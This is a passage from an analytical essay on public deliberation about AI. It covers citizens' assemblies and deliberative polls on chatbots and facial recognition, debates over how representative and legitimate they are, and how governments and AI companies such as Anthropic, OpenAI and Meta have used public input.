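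The Council was closer to the general public than to the strictest campaigners on whether the police should have facial recognition. In its survey, the ICO found that 63% of people were comfortable with the police using it, rising to 78% when it was for finding missing people. Many Council members accepted some loss of privacy in return for safety, and the Council wrote in one recommendation that cameras watching crowds outside a railway station seemed "ok". It did not recommend a complete ban on police use, and members pointed out that criminals would opt out of police cameras if everyone were allowed to.

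The Council's views on safeguards were closer to those of the campaigners. Members wanted a biometrics act with penalties that might include prison, and an independent body that could refuse to license a use. They also recommended that nobody roll out the technology on a large scale until laws were in place, and Liberty was still demanding nearly the same thing in 2026. Members were suspicious of private companies too, and didn't see why, for example, a supermarket should share biometric data with a gym. The wider public is also much less accepting of facial recognition by businesses than by the police.

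Ordinary people may side with Liberty once they have studied the issue, but the Council can't show that they do. The institute designed it to explore the reasons for people's views rather than to measure how many held them. Also, more than four in ten people in Liberty's own 2026 poll wanted laws first without having studied the issue. The institute had called for a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019, before it chose the Council's evidence. An oversight group checked that the process was balanced, but some of its members also spoke to the Council as experts.

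In November 2022, some members had a chance to apply what they had learned when the data protection regulator asked them about its planned approach to biometrics, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public*.

### Did discussion change anyone's mind?

The best evidence that deliberation changes opinions about AI comes from a poll on chatbots that Stanford ran with Meta in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta chose these countries, which all have many Meta users.

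The pollster YouGov surveyed about 16,000 members of its opt-in panels. It then assigned those interested in participating either to a group that Stanford invited to a weekend of online discussion or to a control group that only answered the questionnaire twice. An automated moderator ran the small-group discussions, managing the queue to speak and encouraging people who had said nothing. Participants considered 38 proposals, with arguments for and against each, and rated them from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

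The control group matters because people may change their minds for reasons that have nothing to do with the discussion, such as a story in the news. The researchers therefore subtracted any change in the control group from the change among participants:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

This is how it worked for the proposal that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service even without informing them.

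| Country | Participants before | Participants after | Participants' change | Controls' change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |

Participants turned against the idea in all four countries, and the effect was statistically significant in three. In Germany, the control group moved about half as far without any discussion, and the remaining effect could have been due to chance.

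People became more accepting of the same proposal when it came with safeguards. Support for using past conversations, provided users are informed and can see and delete them, rose from 67% to 78% in the United States and from 75% to 88% in Spain. The effect was again significant everywhere except Germany. So participants cared more about whether the user knew and had some control, rather than becoming more permissive or restrictive about data in general.

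Views on human-like chatbots followed a similar pattern. After deliberating, between 64% and 79% of participants in each country opposed making chatbots as human-like as possible without telling the user, while between 52% and 63% supported it if the user knew. The evidence that discussion caused this is weaker here, because its effect on views was significant only in Brazil for the first proposal and only in Spain for the second.

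On some questions people became more permissive. Before the weekend, 34% of Americans and 22% of Spaniards wanted chatbots to remind users in every reply that they were talking to a machine. Afterwards, 19% and 6% did, and more people preferred occasional reminders or a single notice at the start, perhaps because they had imagined using such a chatbot.

Discussion can also help people without an opinion form one. The share of Germans who thought informed users should be able to use chatbots however they liked, including for romance, rose from 26% to 37%, while opposition stayed at about 50%. The share who said they didn't know fell from 13% to 5%, which could account for most of the new support.

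Chang and colleagues published 144 comparisons with the control group, covering 36 proposals in four countries, and 30 were statistically significant. If deliberation had no effect, about seven would have been significant by chance. Deliberation evidently changed some views, but most stayed roughly the same. Spain had eleven significant effects and the United States only four. The researchers reasonably point out that it is also useful to know when an opinion does not change after a weekend of counterarguments.

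They also report that participants became more positive about AI in general. The share who thought that AI had a positive impact rose by between four and nine percentage points in each country, reaching 54% in the United States and 82% in Brazil. This would fit what happened in Switzerland. But the comparisons with the control group cover only the policy proposals, so we don't know whether that group became more positive too. Many participants also tried a chatbot for the first time between the two questionnaires. In the United States, the share who had used one rose from 60% to 71%, and using a chatbot may have improved their view of AI more than the discussions did.

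Even the comparisons with a control group may be skewed by who chose to take part. Only 39% of the people invited to the discussions took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second questionnaire. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots with strangers may be more open to changing their minds than people who only fill in a form, and subtracting the control group's change doesn't correct for that. In Germany, the two groups also differed on 13 of the 36 proposals before the discussions, though mostly by small amounts.

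The participants learned quite a lot about some things but were still not experts by the end. On what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, the share of correct answers rose by about 7 percentage points in Brazil and by between 16 and 21 points elsewhere. But after the weekend, only 37% of Americans and 49% of Germans picked an accurate definition of how chatbots work, and Brazilians did slightly worse on this question than before.

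### Conditions for AI agents

Stanford and Meta then held a forum on AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf, in October 2024. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) describes a poll in which nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how proactive and how human-like agents should be. Another 1,033 people were in a control group. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that, before a national deliberation there, people were most excited about using AI to find information and least excited about using it for companionship.

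Five more companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, joined Meta for a third poll in November 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people wanted agents to ask about their culture rather than guess it from their location or language.

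These findings resemble those on chatbots and facial recognition. In each case, people accepted a use that worried them if someone could check or stop it. But the summaries of the 2025 poll don't give before-and-after figures, so it is unclear how much of this caution or openness came from the discussion. Even without a briefing, many people would probably say that an agent should ask before spending their money.

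### Who sets the question

Whoever organises an exercise can influence its results, even when a fair lottery chooses the members. The Swiss assembly proposed lasting funding for AI research and named its host, EPFL, as an example of where the money could go. An EPFL professor had introduced members to the subject on the first day and spoken again on the second. Members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, though people don't always notice when someone has influenced them. The members may have wanted to fund universities anyway. In the survey beforehand, 57% of people had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies.

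Organisers have much more influence over who takes part when they invite people because of their jobs. In spring 2026, the University of Edinburgh held a one-day "stakeholder assembly" of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. According to the university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, the assembly's report called for investment in AI skills, a legal test of public benefit before companies can use Scottish health data, and community trusts to share the gains from new data centres. It also called for long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which the university hosts.

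Stakeholders know things that a random group would take days to learn, and a health service manager may well have spotted problems with data that the Swiss members missed. But stakeholders are less useful for finding out what the public would think, because people who work with AI or hope to get funding for it have different interests from everyone else. The Edinburgh report seems to recognise this, since it also recommended a permanent citizens' assembly on AI with randomly chosen members.

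Organisers also decide which topics are off the subject. In Snohomish County, Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, complained that facilitators kept steering people away from the environmental effects of data centres because they wanted to focus on what the county could control. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix. Members also wanted to hear from county employees, but the county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. That may have worked, but it meant members wrote rules for employees they couldn't question.

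### Frontier AI is almost absent

None of the organisers in the table made the pace or limits of frontier AI development their main question. Snohomish County has no power over that development, and Meta wanted advice about products. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists events about chatbots and agents, and one in Taiwan about using AI to improve information integrity.

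The Swiss assembly had the best opportunity to address the building of more powerful models, because members chose their own issues. In the survey beforehand, 63% of people were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and when they chose policy priorities, more than a fifth of their choices were for preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. But none of the assembly's proposals deals with building more powerful models. The members came closest in their preamble, where they said that AI was perhaps developing too fast for politics and that they wanted to limit its power to make decisions by itself.

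The participants may have become less worried about losing control of AI, or thought Switzerland could do little about it. The subject may also have hardly come up. The first day's speakers covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, data security and digital sovereignty, and people are more likely to write proposals about what they have just heard.

Some exercises in 2026 came closer to addressing catastrophic risk but did not fill the gap. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) presents the recommendations of a group that studied the risks of AI for five weeks and decided by consensus. The first recommendation was about data centres' use of water and energy. Project Save the World campaigns on global dangers, so unless it picked the members by lottery, their agreement may largely reflect who wanted to join. About 65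 Brussels residents were also due to meet in autumn 2026, but their topic was responsible digital technology in general (Hannaert, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, 2026).

In September 2026, the campaign Citizens' Track on AI was still designing community assemblies, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a worldwide assembly on the pace of frontier AI (Landemore, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, 2026).

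The lack of such an exercise is surprising, because the subject suits the method. Engineers have no special authority on how much risk from frontier AI a society should bear. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally good at making this kind of judgment, which doesn't usually require members to diagnose a technical emergency.

So nobody knows whether the 64% of Americans who think AI is developing too fast would still think so after four days of study. Judging by the chatbot poll, they might accept more powerful models on certain conditions. But users who dislike a chatbot's memory of their conversations can delete it, whereas they can't remove the risk of an engineered pandemic themselves. An assembly on frontier AI would have to work out which conditions, if any, would be enough.

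## What does a citizens' assembly show about people who were not in it?

If an assembly on frontier AI did agree on such conditions, we would know what perhaps 40 people thought after several days of study. A government would also want to know what everyone else would think if they had studied the subject.

James Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll, argues that a good sample can tell us about people who were not in it. He wrote in 1991 that such a poll shows what people would think if they had "a more adequate chance" to study an issue (quoted in Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*). Fishkin (2020), in *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, gives the example of a Japanese plan in 2011 to replace the state pension with private funds that each worker would invest. Other polls put support at close to 70%. In the deliberative poll, support fell from 69%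 before the discussions to 29% afterwards. Fishkin attributes the drop to people realising that they would bear the investment risk themselves.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Before the discussion, the members resemble the public, both in who they are and in what they think.
2. The question, the briefing and the witnesses are balanced, so members change their minds because of good arguments.
3. Another sample that went through the same process would reach much the same conclusion.
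4. Therefore the conclusion is roughly what the public would think under good conditions.

In *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, Fishkin makes this claim only for fairly large samples. He thinks a jury of 25 is too small for anyone to check whether it was representative, or whether its members' opinions changed by more than chance. Promoters of citizens' assemblies often describe groups not much bigger than that as representative.

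### Forty people

The typical exercise has 40 members, according to Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, who used a database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Three quarters of the exercises had fewer than 78. If 60% of the population holds a view, the usual 95% margin of error for a random sample of 40 is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) ≈ 0.15

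So the share of members who arrive with that view could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%. In a purely random sample of 40, fewer than 20 members would hold it about 7% of the time, and exactly 20 would hold it another 5% or 6% of the time. About one assembly in eight would therefore start without a majority for something most of the public favoured.

Small samples are much more reliable when opinion is lopsided. If 70% of the public held a view, the chance that fewer than 20 members of a 40-person assembly shared it would be well under 1%. An assembly of that size could probably show that the public wants some regulation of AI, but it would be almost useless for a close question, such as the choice between regulated data centres and no data centres. Reducing the margin of error to five points takes about 370 people. Decades ago, the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed something like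 a citizens' assembly, with about a thousand people deliberating for perhaps a year.

### The people who say no

Refusals can distort an assembly more than chance does. In the OECD's figures, a median of 4% of the people organisers contacted were willing to take part. Organisers count acceptance differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. For a British assembly on Brexit in 2017, 55% of 5,000 people were interested in principle, but only 23% agreed to enter the selection pool. For the Swiss assembly on AI, the figure was 2.5%.

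A low acceptance rate would not bias the pool of volunteers if people refused at random. But suppose the public is evenly split on a technology, and 5% of its supporters accept the invitation compared with 3% of its opponents. The overall rate is then 4%, and supporters make up 62.5% of the volunteers. Inviting ten times as many people would reduce the random error but not the 12.5-point bias.

Spada and Peixoto cite research from 2017 on why people refuse to take part. Some were busy, disliked public meetings or doubted their own competence, while others felt alienated from politics or expected the assembly to change nothing. Alienation could matter for an assembly on police cameras, because people who distrust the police are much less likely to support facial recognition. If distrustful people declined their invitations, the assembly would lean towards supporting the cameras even if its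 members matched the population by age, sex and education.

Stratifying the lottery prevents freak results such as an assembly with hardly any women. It can also correct for differences in who volunteers, but only on characteristics that the organisers measure. They could ask about trust in the police and set a target for that too. Even then, a distrustful person who volunteers for four days of discussion may be more open to persuasion than one who doesn't.

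Small assemblies also can't include every combination of characteristics. With five groups each for age, income, education and region, and two for gender, there are 1,250 combinations. Kyle Redman, who designs and runs mini-publics, replied in a published correspondence, *How representative is it really?* (Redman, Spada and Peixoto), that a random sample doesn't need one person from each combination. He is right, since an ordinary poll of 1,000 people doesn't have that either. But pollsters can give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. An assembly gives each member one vote, and weighting those votes still couldn't add arguments that nobody in the room made.

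A lottery makes an assembly harder for organised groups to capture than an open consultation. When Barack Obama invited Americans to submit and vote on questions online in 2009, seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget were about legalising marijuana, which people attributed to a campaign by a pro-legalisation group. Liberty could urge its supporters to answer the Home Office's consultation on facial recognition, but it couldn't have got them picked for an assembly. Spada and Peixoto think this protection against organised minorities is a better argument for assemblies than the claim that they represent everyone.

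### Who chooses the question and the witnesses

An assembly's organisers can frame an issue more thoroughly than a pollster can, because members spend days with the organisers' materials. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* takes organisers through defining the issue and setting the budget and timeline, all of which limit what members can conclude. Suppose a government asks which safety tests a frontier model should pass before release. Members could deliberate for four days without discussing whether anyone should build the model, and the government could then announce that informed citizens supported release with tests. A survey has the same fault if it offers a ban or no rules as options, but not safety standards.

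The method Fishkin (2018) describes has several safeguards. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the issue sets the agenda and prepares the briefing, which should contain the strongest arguments on each side. Participants give their final views in confidential questionnaires, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group. Redman favours letting assembly members choose speakers to call, which gives them some protection if the committee has left something out.

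These safeguards work best when people agree on what the two sides are. If an assembly on frontier AI gave an optimist and a pessimist equal time, worried experts would be overrepresented compared with Pew's sample, in which most experts expected AI to be good for the country. If it divided the time in proportion to expert opinion, the result would depend on who counted as an expert. Even a fair-minded committee would have to decide how many hours to spend on human extinction and how many on jobs.

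Spada and Peixoto describe a European exercise from their own experience, in which fewer than 2% of those invited accepted and members met for two weekends and one online event, without briefing packs. The recommendations fitted the government's existing plans and repeated what the experts had said. This is only an anecdote, and the members may have found the experts convincing. To measure the organisers' influence properly, someone would have to give similar assemblies different briefings and compare the results.

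### Would another assembly agree?

Two assemblies given identical briefings might reach different conclusions. Survey respondents answer separately, but assembly members influence one another, so one persuasive member could change the result. Spada and Peixoto compare an assembly to a single group in a medical trial that gives everyone in a group the same treatment. Adding members to that group doesn't show what would happen in other groups. Researchers would need to run several assemblies and average their conclusions, and Spada and Peixoto knew of nobody who had done so.

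Results would be fairly easy to average across deliberative polls, where everyone rates the same proposals, but difficult to average across assemblies that write their own. The closest evidence on AI comes from Stanford and Meta's poll on chatbots. Participants in all four countries turned against letting companies use past conversations without telling users, so that result was probably not a fluke of one event. Other results varied more between countries, but differences between the countries could explain that. The poll therefore can't show how much two German samples would have differed.

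Redman would address the problem of small samples by requiring 80% support for a recommendation, as many guides advise. If only half the public held a view, the chance that at least 32 of 40 randomly chosen people would hold it is less than one in 10,000. But this calculation applies to opinions that people bring with them, not to those they form together. If the lottery happened to miss everyone who knew the best argument against a proposal, 95% of members might support it, and the 80% rule would not reveal the mistake.

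An assembly can show that ordinary people can reach a conclusion on a difficult subject, and it can show which arguments persuaded its members. It is much weaker evidence of how many others would agree.

### Does the assembly have authority over anyone else?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont has an objection that would apply even to a perfectly representative assembly. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) argues that defenders of mini-publics want them to be both a mirror of the people and a filter that improves their opinions. Members resemble the public when they arrive, but less so as they learn more. If the assembly's conclusion matches public opinion, there was little point in holding it, and if it doesn't, members can't claim to speak for the public.

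Suppose an assembly votes 65 to 35 in favour of facial recognition on every high street. A woman who wasn't there can't assume she would have voted with the 65, because the 35 heard the same evidence and disagreed. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls it "blind deference" to accept people's decisions without reason to expect them to share your values and aims. Following a charity's or political party's advice is different, because you can choose one that shares your aims.

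Lafont goes too far in saying that outsiders have no more reason to identify with the majority than with the minority. If the assembly mirrored the public, 65% of people would have ended up in the majority had they taken part, so someone who knew nothing about her own values could expect to be in it. Lafont accepts a similar argument from Robert Goodin, about someone who defers to majorities because majority rule gives people their way most often. But people usually know something about their own values, and someone who cares unusually strongly about privacy would have good reason to expect to be in the 35% minority.

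Fishkin replies that nobody has to follow an assembly blindly, because it can publish its reasons. Governments also have to make some decision, and he asks whether they should listen to the public when it has thought about the issue or when it hasn't. Most people take no part in either an ordinary poll or a deliberative one, so Lafont's complaint applies to both. His argument is a good reason to prefer the deliberative poll as a source of advice, but it doesn't show that the poll should overrule a parliament, which also has time to study the issue and whose members the public can remove.

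Fishkin accepts that the sample is second best. Since 2004 he has also advocated a Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the government would pay everyone to discuss politics in their local area. If nearly everyone took part, few people would have to defer to a discussion they had missed. The holiday would be expensive, although he thinks online groups with automated moderators could make it cheaper.

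The political theorist Hélène Landemore would give lotteries a much larger role than Fishkin would. Kubikova's *The Theoretical Debate about the Sortition Turn* notes that Fishkin wants them to complement existing institutions, whereas Landemore's book *Open Democracy* (2020) proposes a democracy that no longer rests on elections. Landemore's *Deliberative Democracy as Open, Not (Just) Representative Democracy* separates deliberative democracy, a theory of what makes decisions legitimate, from representative democracy, a set of institutions. On her view, people chosen by lottery can be democratic representatives because everyone had an equal chance of being chosen. Elections don't offer that equal chance, since winning one takes money, contacts and confidence. Her latest book, *Politics Without Politicians*, proposes removing the politicians in Washington, according to The Nation (2026).

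An equal chance of power can be very small. In a country with 50 million adults, an assembly that picked 100 new members every year would give each person about a 1 in 8,000 chance of serving over 60 years. Everyone else would live under its decisions with no vote and no way to remove its members. Landemore could answer that one vote among millions rarely changes anything, and that most people have even less chance of entering parliament. But voters can together dismiss a government, and voting is the kind of public act that Beetham thought conferred legitimacy, while people who lose a lottery have done nothing comparable. Lafont and Nadia Urbinati continue the argument in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), which, according to Pénigaud de Mourgues's *The Oasis and the Mirage*, defends democracy against government by lottery.

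How much this dispute matters depends on what power an assembly has. Lafont's objection has little force against an assembly that only advises, because elected politicians can reject a strange recommendation. She even thinks minorities could use mini-publics to challenge the majority. If an assembly on facial recognition agreed with Liberty, for example, Liberty could cite the result to urge everyone else to reconsider, but not to end the debate.

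An assembly that sets an agenda has more power, since it can force a parliament or the voters to consider something they would rather avoid, but the parliament or the voters still decide. Dahl thought one of his assemblies could set the agenda for the others. When an assembly makes the decision itself, nobody can correct an unlucky sample or a slanted briefing. South Korea came close to letting an assembly decide in 2017, when, by Fishkin's account, it used a national deliberative poll to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Frontier AI would be a harder case because many of the people at risk live in other countries and could not be in a national sample.

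Advice can turn into a decision, as when Mongolia adopted constitutional changes that a deliberative poll had recommended. Fishkin asks whether Lafont would object to that. Voters could also follow an assembly's recommendations without examining the arguments. Bächtiger and Goldberg, in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, think these recommendations can be a trustworthy signal for some citizens. Lafont agrees that they can prompt people to look at the arguments, but worries about voters who don't look. If enough of them followed the assembly in a referendum, a proposal that 65% of people would otherwise have supported might get 80%, and its opponents would look more isolated than they were.

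### Do outsiders accept the result?

Surveys suggest that many people trust citizens' assemblies, though whether they should is a separate question. DemocracyNext cites a 2020 Pew survey of France, Germany, Britain and the United States in which an average of 77% thought it important for governments to create assemblies. In a 2021 survey of France, Germany, Britain and Italy, between 55% and 71% of respondents, depending on the country, thought governments should have to carry out assemblies' recommendations. However, many respondents had probably never come across an assembly, and it is easy to support binding recommendations before knowing what they are.

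*Scaling Up* (Germann, 2022) reports an experiment that varied whether a mini-public had taken part, whether the final decision followed its advice, and whether parliament or a referendum made that decision. People thought the process was fairer, and were more willing to accept a decision they disliked, when a mini-public was involved. These benefits largely disappeared if the decision went against the mini-public's advice, so a government that holds an assembly for show may gain very little. People also saw the process as considerably more legitimate when a referendum made the decision instead of parliament, so they evidently value having a vote themselves.

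People outside an assembly also care who its members are. Lafont discusses a study by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, which found that people were more likely to accept an assembly's decision if they saw its members as being like them, whether or not they liked the outcome. Respondents wanted some members who shared their position on the issue and some who opposed it. Lafont points out that "like me" is vague. Someone may trust an assembly because its members aren't politicians and still refuse to be bound by members who disagree with her.

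Political scientists call it losers' consent when people accept a decision as legitimate even though they wanted a different one. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could encourage it. They recruited 181 Americans through Prolific, the online survey company, to vote on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage. Some participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI program about their lives and opinions. Some also saw a chart of other people's positions, which a language model had predicted from such interviews, and could listen to recordings of those people describing their experiences. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

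The chart raised trust in the decision by about 0.7 standard deviations, a large effect, and people's understanding of how it was made by slightly more. Its effect on their willingness to comply was only half as big and could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). It did not meaningfully change their views of the policies. Among people who had done the interview, the chart raised trust by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process, so losing upset them more. If that is right, members of a real assembly might be especially angry if a government ignored them.

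Participants in the experiment never talked to one another or heard from experts, as members of a citizens' assembly do, and complying with an imaginary decision required nothing of them. The researchers also chose which people appeared in the chart so that the crowd seemed to oppose whatever the participant wanted. This was a sensible way to put every participant on the losing side, but it means the chart increased people's trust in a vote that had never really taken place. A government could use the same method to win acceptance for a decision it had already made.

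## What do governments and AI companies do with the public's answers?

A government can consult the public and still do what it had planned. Uptake is the extent to which a decision-maker changes its decision because of what the public said. It is hard to measure because nobody knows what the decision would have been otherwise. For example, a ministry that drops an unpopular clause after a consultation may have been about to drop it anyway. An unchanged draft is also hard to interpret, because the ministry may have ignored everyone or most people may have liked the draft.

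Organisations use public input in at least four ways, and each tends to leave different evidence.

| Use | What happens to the answers | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| To decide | They settle the matter | A promise, made before anyone answered, to carry out the result |
| To inform | Officials weigh them with other considerations | A draft and a final version that differ, with reasons for what officials accepted and rejected |
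| To justify | Officials cite them in support of a decision already taken | Contracts signed or a launch date fixed before the answers came in |
| To delay | They postpone a decision that officials would rather avoid | No date for a decision, or another consultation on a question people have already answered |

One exercise can serve several of these purposes, since a minister may want political cover while the civil servants running the consultation want advice. For example, the British government's consultation on facial recognition shaped a planned law, although the government was already paying for more vans equipped with the technology.

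A promise made before the public answers is the most useful evidence because the organisation can't adjust it to suit the answers. The International Association for Public Participation, a professional body for people who run public participation exercises, publishes a scale with a promise for each level. At the "consult" level, an organisation promises to tell people how their input influenced the decision, and at the "empower" level it promises, "We will implement what you decide."

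### Three governments ask about AI

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, used a version of this scale to compare three government consultations on AI.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models that anyone can download | A national AI roadmap | Safe and responsible AI |
| Time to reply | Five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 | Two months in 2023 |
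| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (36% of the 447 published) |

None of the three governments made it easy for ordinary people to answer. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia's science ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Australia did more, with a discussion paper, an online town hall for 345 people and a series of smaller meetings. Its public may also have been more interested, because during the consultation a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had unlawfully used an automated system to reclaim welfare payments.

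The American agency's head said it had "listened to concerns" but didn't say what they were, and its final report didn't show how the comments had influenced it. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, which was enough time to read the 73 forms but hardly enough to rethink a national plan. The ministry said public comments had improved the document, and told the researchers by email that its technical team had analysed them carefully. But the roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and didn't mark any changes.

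Australia left the best record. Five months after its consultation closed, it published a report that matched people's concerns to planned measures, including a temporary group of experts to help design rules for AI. Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless concluded that none of the three governments was "responsive", because none had really changed its policy. That seems a little harsh on Australia, which had at least done something in reply. However, a government might also set up an advisory group to put off a decision. The group worked until September 2024, and whether it was more than a delay depends on what rules followed.

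The researchers also criticise the governments because far fewer than 1% of their people took part. Low turnout matters less if a government only wants to collect arguments. On average across OECD countries, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

### A constitution written by the public

AI companies have run their own exercises, and one tested how public input would change a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them partly on a "constitution", a document that sets out how they should behave. In the early version of this method, a grading model compared two possible answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle chosen by Anthropic's employees. Training then encouraged answers of that kind. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public input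 to AI, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write an alternative constitution.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes what they did:

1. They looked for a sample that was representative by age, gender, income and region, but invited only people who said they had recently talked and read about generative AI. In pilots without this filter, some people had submitted statements that made no sense.
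2. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. Starting from 21 examples, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 each.
3. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, duplicated or technically infeasible, which left 275. One of those it removed would have kept AI from people with criminal records.
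4. Polis identified two groups of voters with different opinions, and the organisers kept only statements that had enough support in both.
5. Anthropic merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between answers.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on balanced information and accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, including disability, though Anthropic described the difference as small.

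The experiment showed that a company can train a model on outsiders' principles without making it noticeably worse. It is weaker evidence of what Americans want, partly because people who hadn't been following AI couldn't take part. The fourth step also removed the hardest disagreements, where it matters most who has the right to decide. For example, some participants wanted AI to put the common good first and others individual liberty, so both statements were dropped.

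Anthropic adopted very little of the result. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution and said it had asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback, but it didn't mention asking the public. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri complains in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that the 79-page document makes no reference to the experiment and uses none of its lessons. The second charge is hard to prove because Anthropic already agreed with about half of what the public said, though only the disability principle can clearly be traced to the participants.

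Even a constitution written entirely by the public would not have applied fully to every Anthropic model. The company says its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Abiri notes that Anthropic told *Time* magazine that models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on it.

### OpenAI's grants and Meta's forums

OpenAI began with *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which offered ten grants of $100,000 each to outside teams that would design a democratic process and try it on at least 500 people. The teams could choose from questions such as when an AI assistant should offer emotional support, or whom an image generator should draw when asked for "a CEO". OpenAI said that it was more interested in the methods than in the answers, and that the results would not be binding.

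OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams applied for grants and ten won. Many of the winners found that people's views changed often, even from one day to the next, so a company that wants to follow public opinion has to decide which day's opinion to follow. Some teams also found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI. OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models.

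OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported that about 1,000 people in 19 countries had each ranked possible answers to sensitive requests. A model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the rules match people's preferences, because the model had previously learned from data about human preferences and could have been relying on that data as well.

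Where participants disagreed with OpenAI's rules, the company's researchers drafted changes and sent them for internal review. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, lists erotica and political content tailored to particular people among the subjects OpenAI deferred. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the changes matched what they had meant. Still, it published its data and recorded changes that it attributed to the public, which is more than the American or Colombian government did.

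OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) said the company was still investing in this work. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the rules, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final version, so the public's input is still only advisory.

It is harder to tell what Meta did after its forums with Stanford. In *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022), Meta promised only that participants would make "non-binding recommendations". After the chatbot forum of October 2023, a Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how to bring such input into its system, but that "the commitment is very real". In August 2026, almost three years later, Meta was still saying that its forums dealt with long-term questions and that acting on the answers could take time. It says it uses the findings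 to "inform product and policy decisions" and has promised periodic updates on their effects.

A promise to be informed by a report is almost impossible to break, because a product team can read the report and change nothing. Before the chatbot forum, Meta could have made a promise that anyone could check, for example that it would stop using people's past conversations without their knowledge if most participants in every country opposed the practice.

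### What the companies didn't ask

The companies mainly asked the public how a model should behave. Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) said that companies put "values" into their models and that these should reflect different viewpoints. Meta's chatbot forum covered how chatbots should give advice and interact with people, according to *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024). None of these exercises asked people whether the company should build a more powerful model, what risk of disaster would be too high, or whether to release the model at all.

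OpenAI limited its grants to model behaviour because it could test the results by changing a model and comparing the two versions. Nobody can test a deployment decision in the same way, by releasing a model to half the world and comparing the two halves. But in the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", which its grants didn't provide.

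Within model behaviour, the public also has less influence over the rules where a mistake would do the most harm. OpenAI ranks its rules by authority, and the highest ones, which users can't override, include those meant to prevent catastrophes. The company says it is less likely to adopt the public's changes to higher-ranked rules. That is sensible if the participants have spent a few minutes ranking answers, since they can't be expected to think of every way a terrorist might exploit a looser rule.

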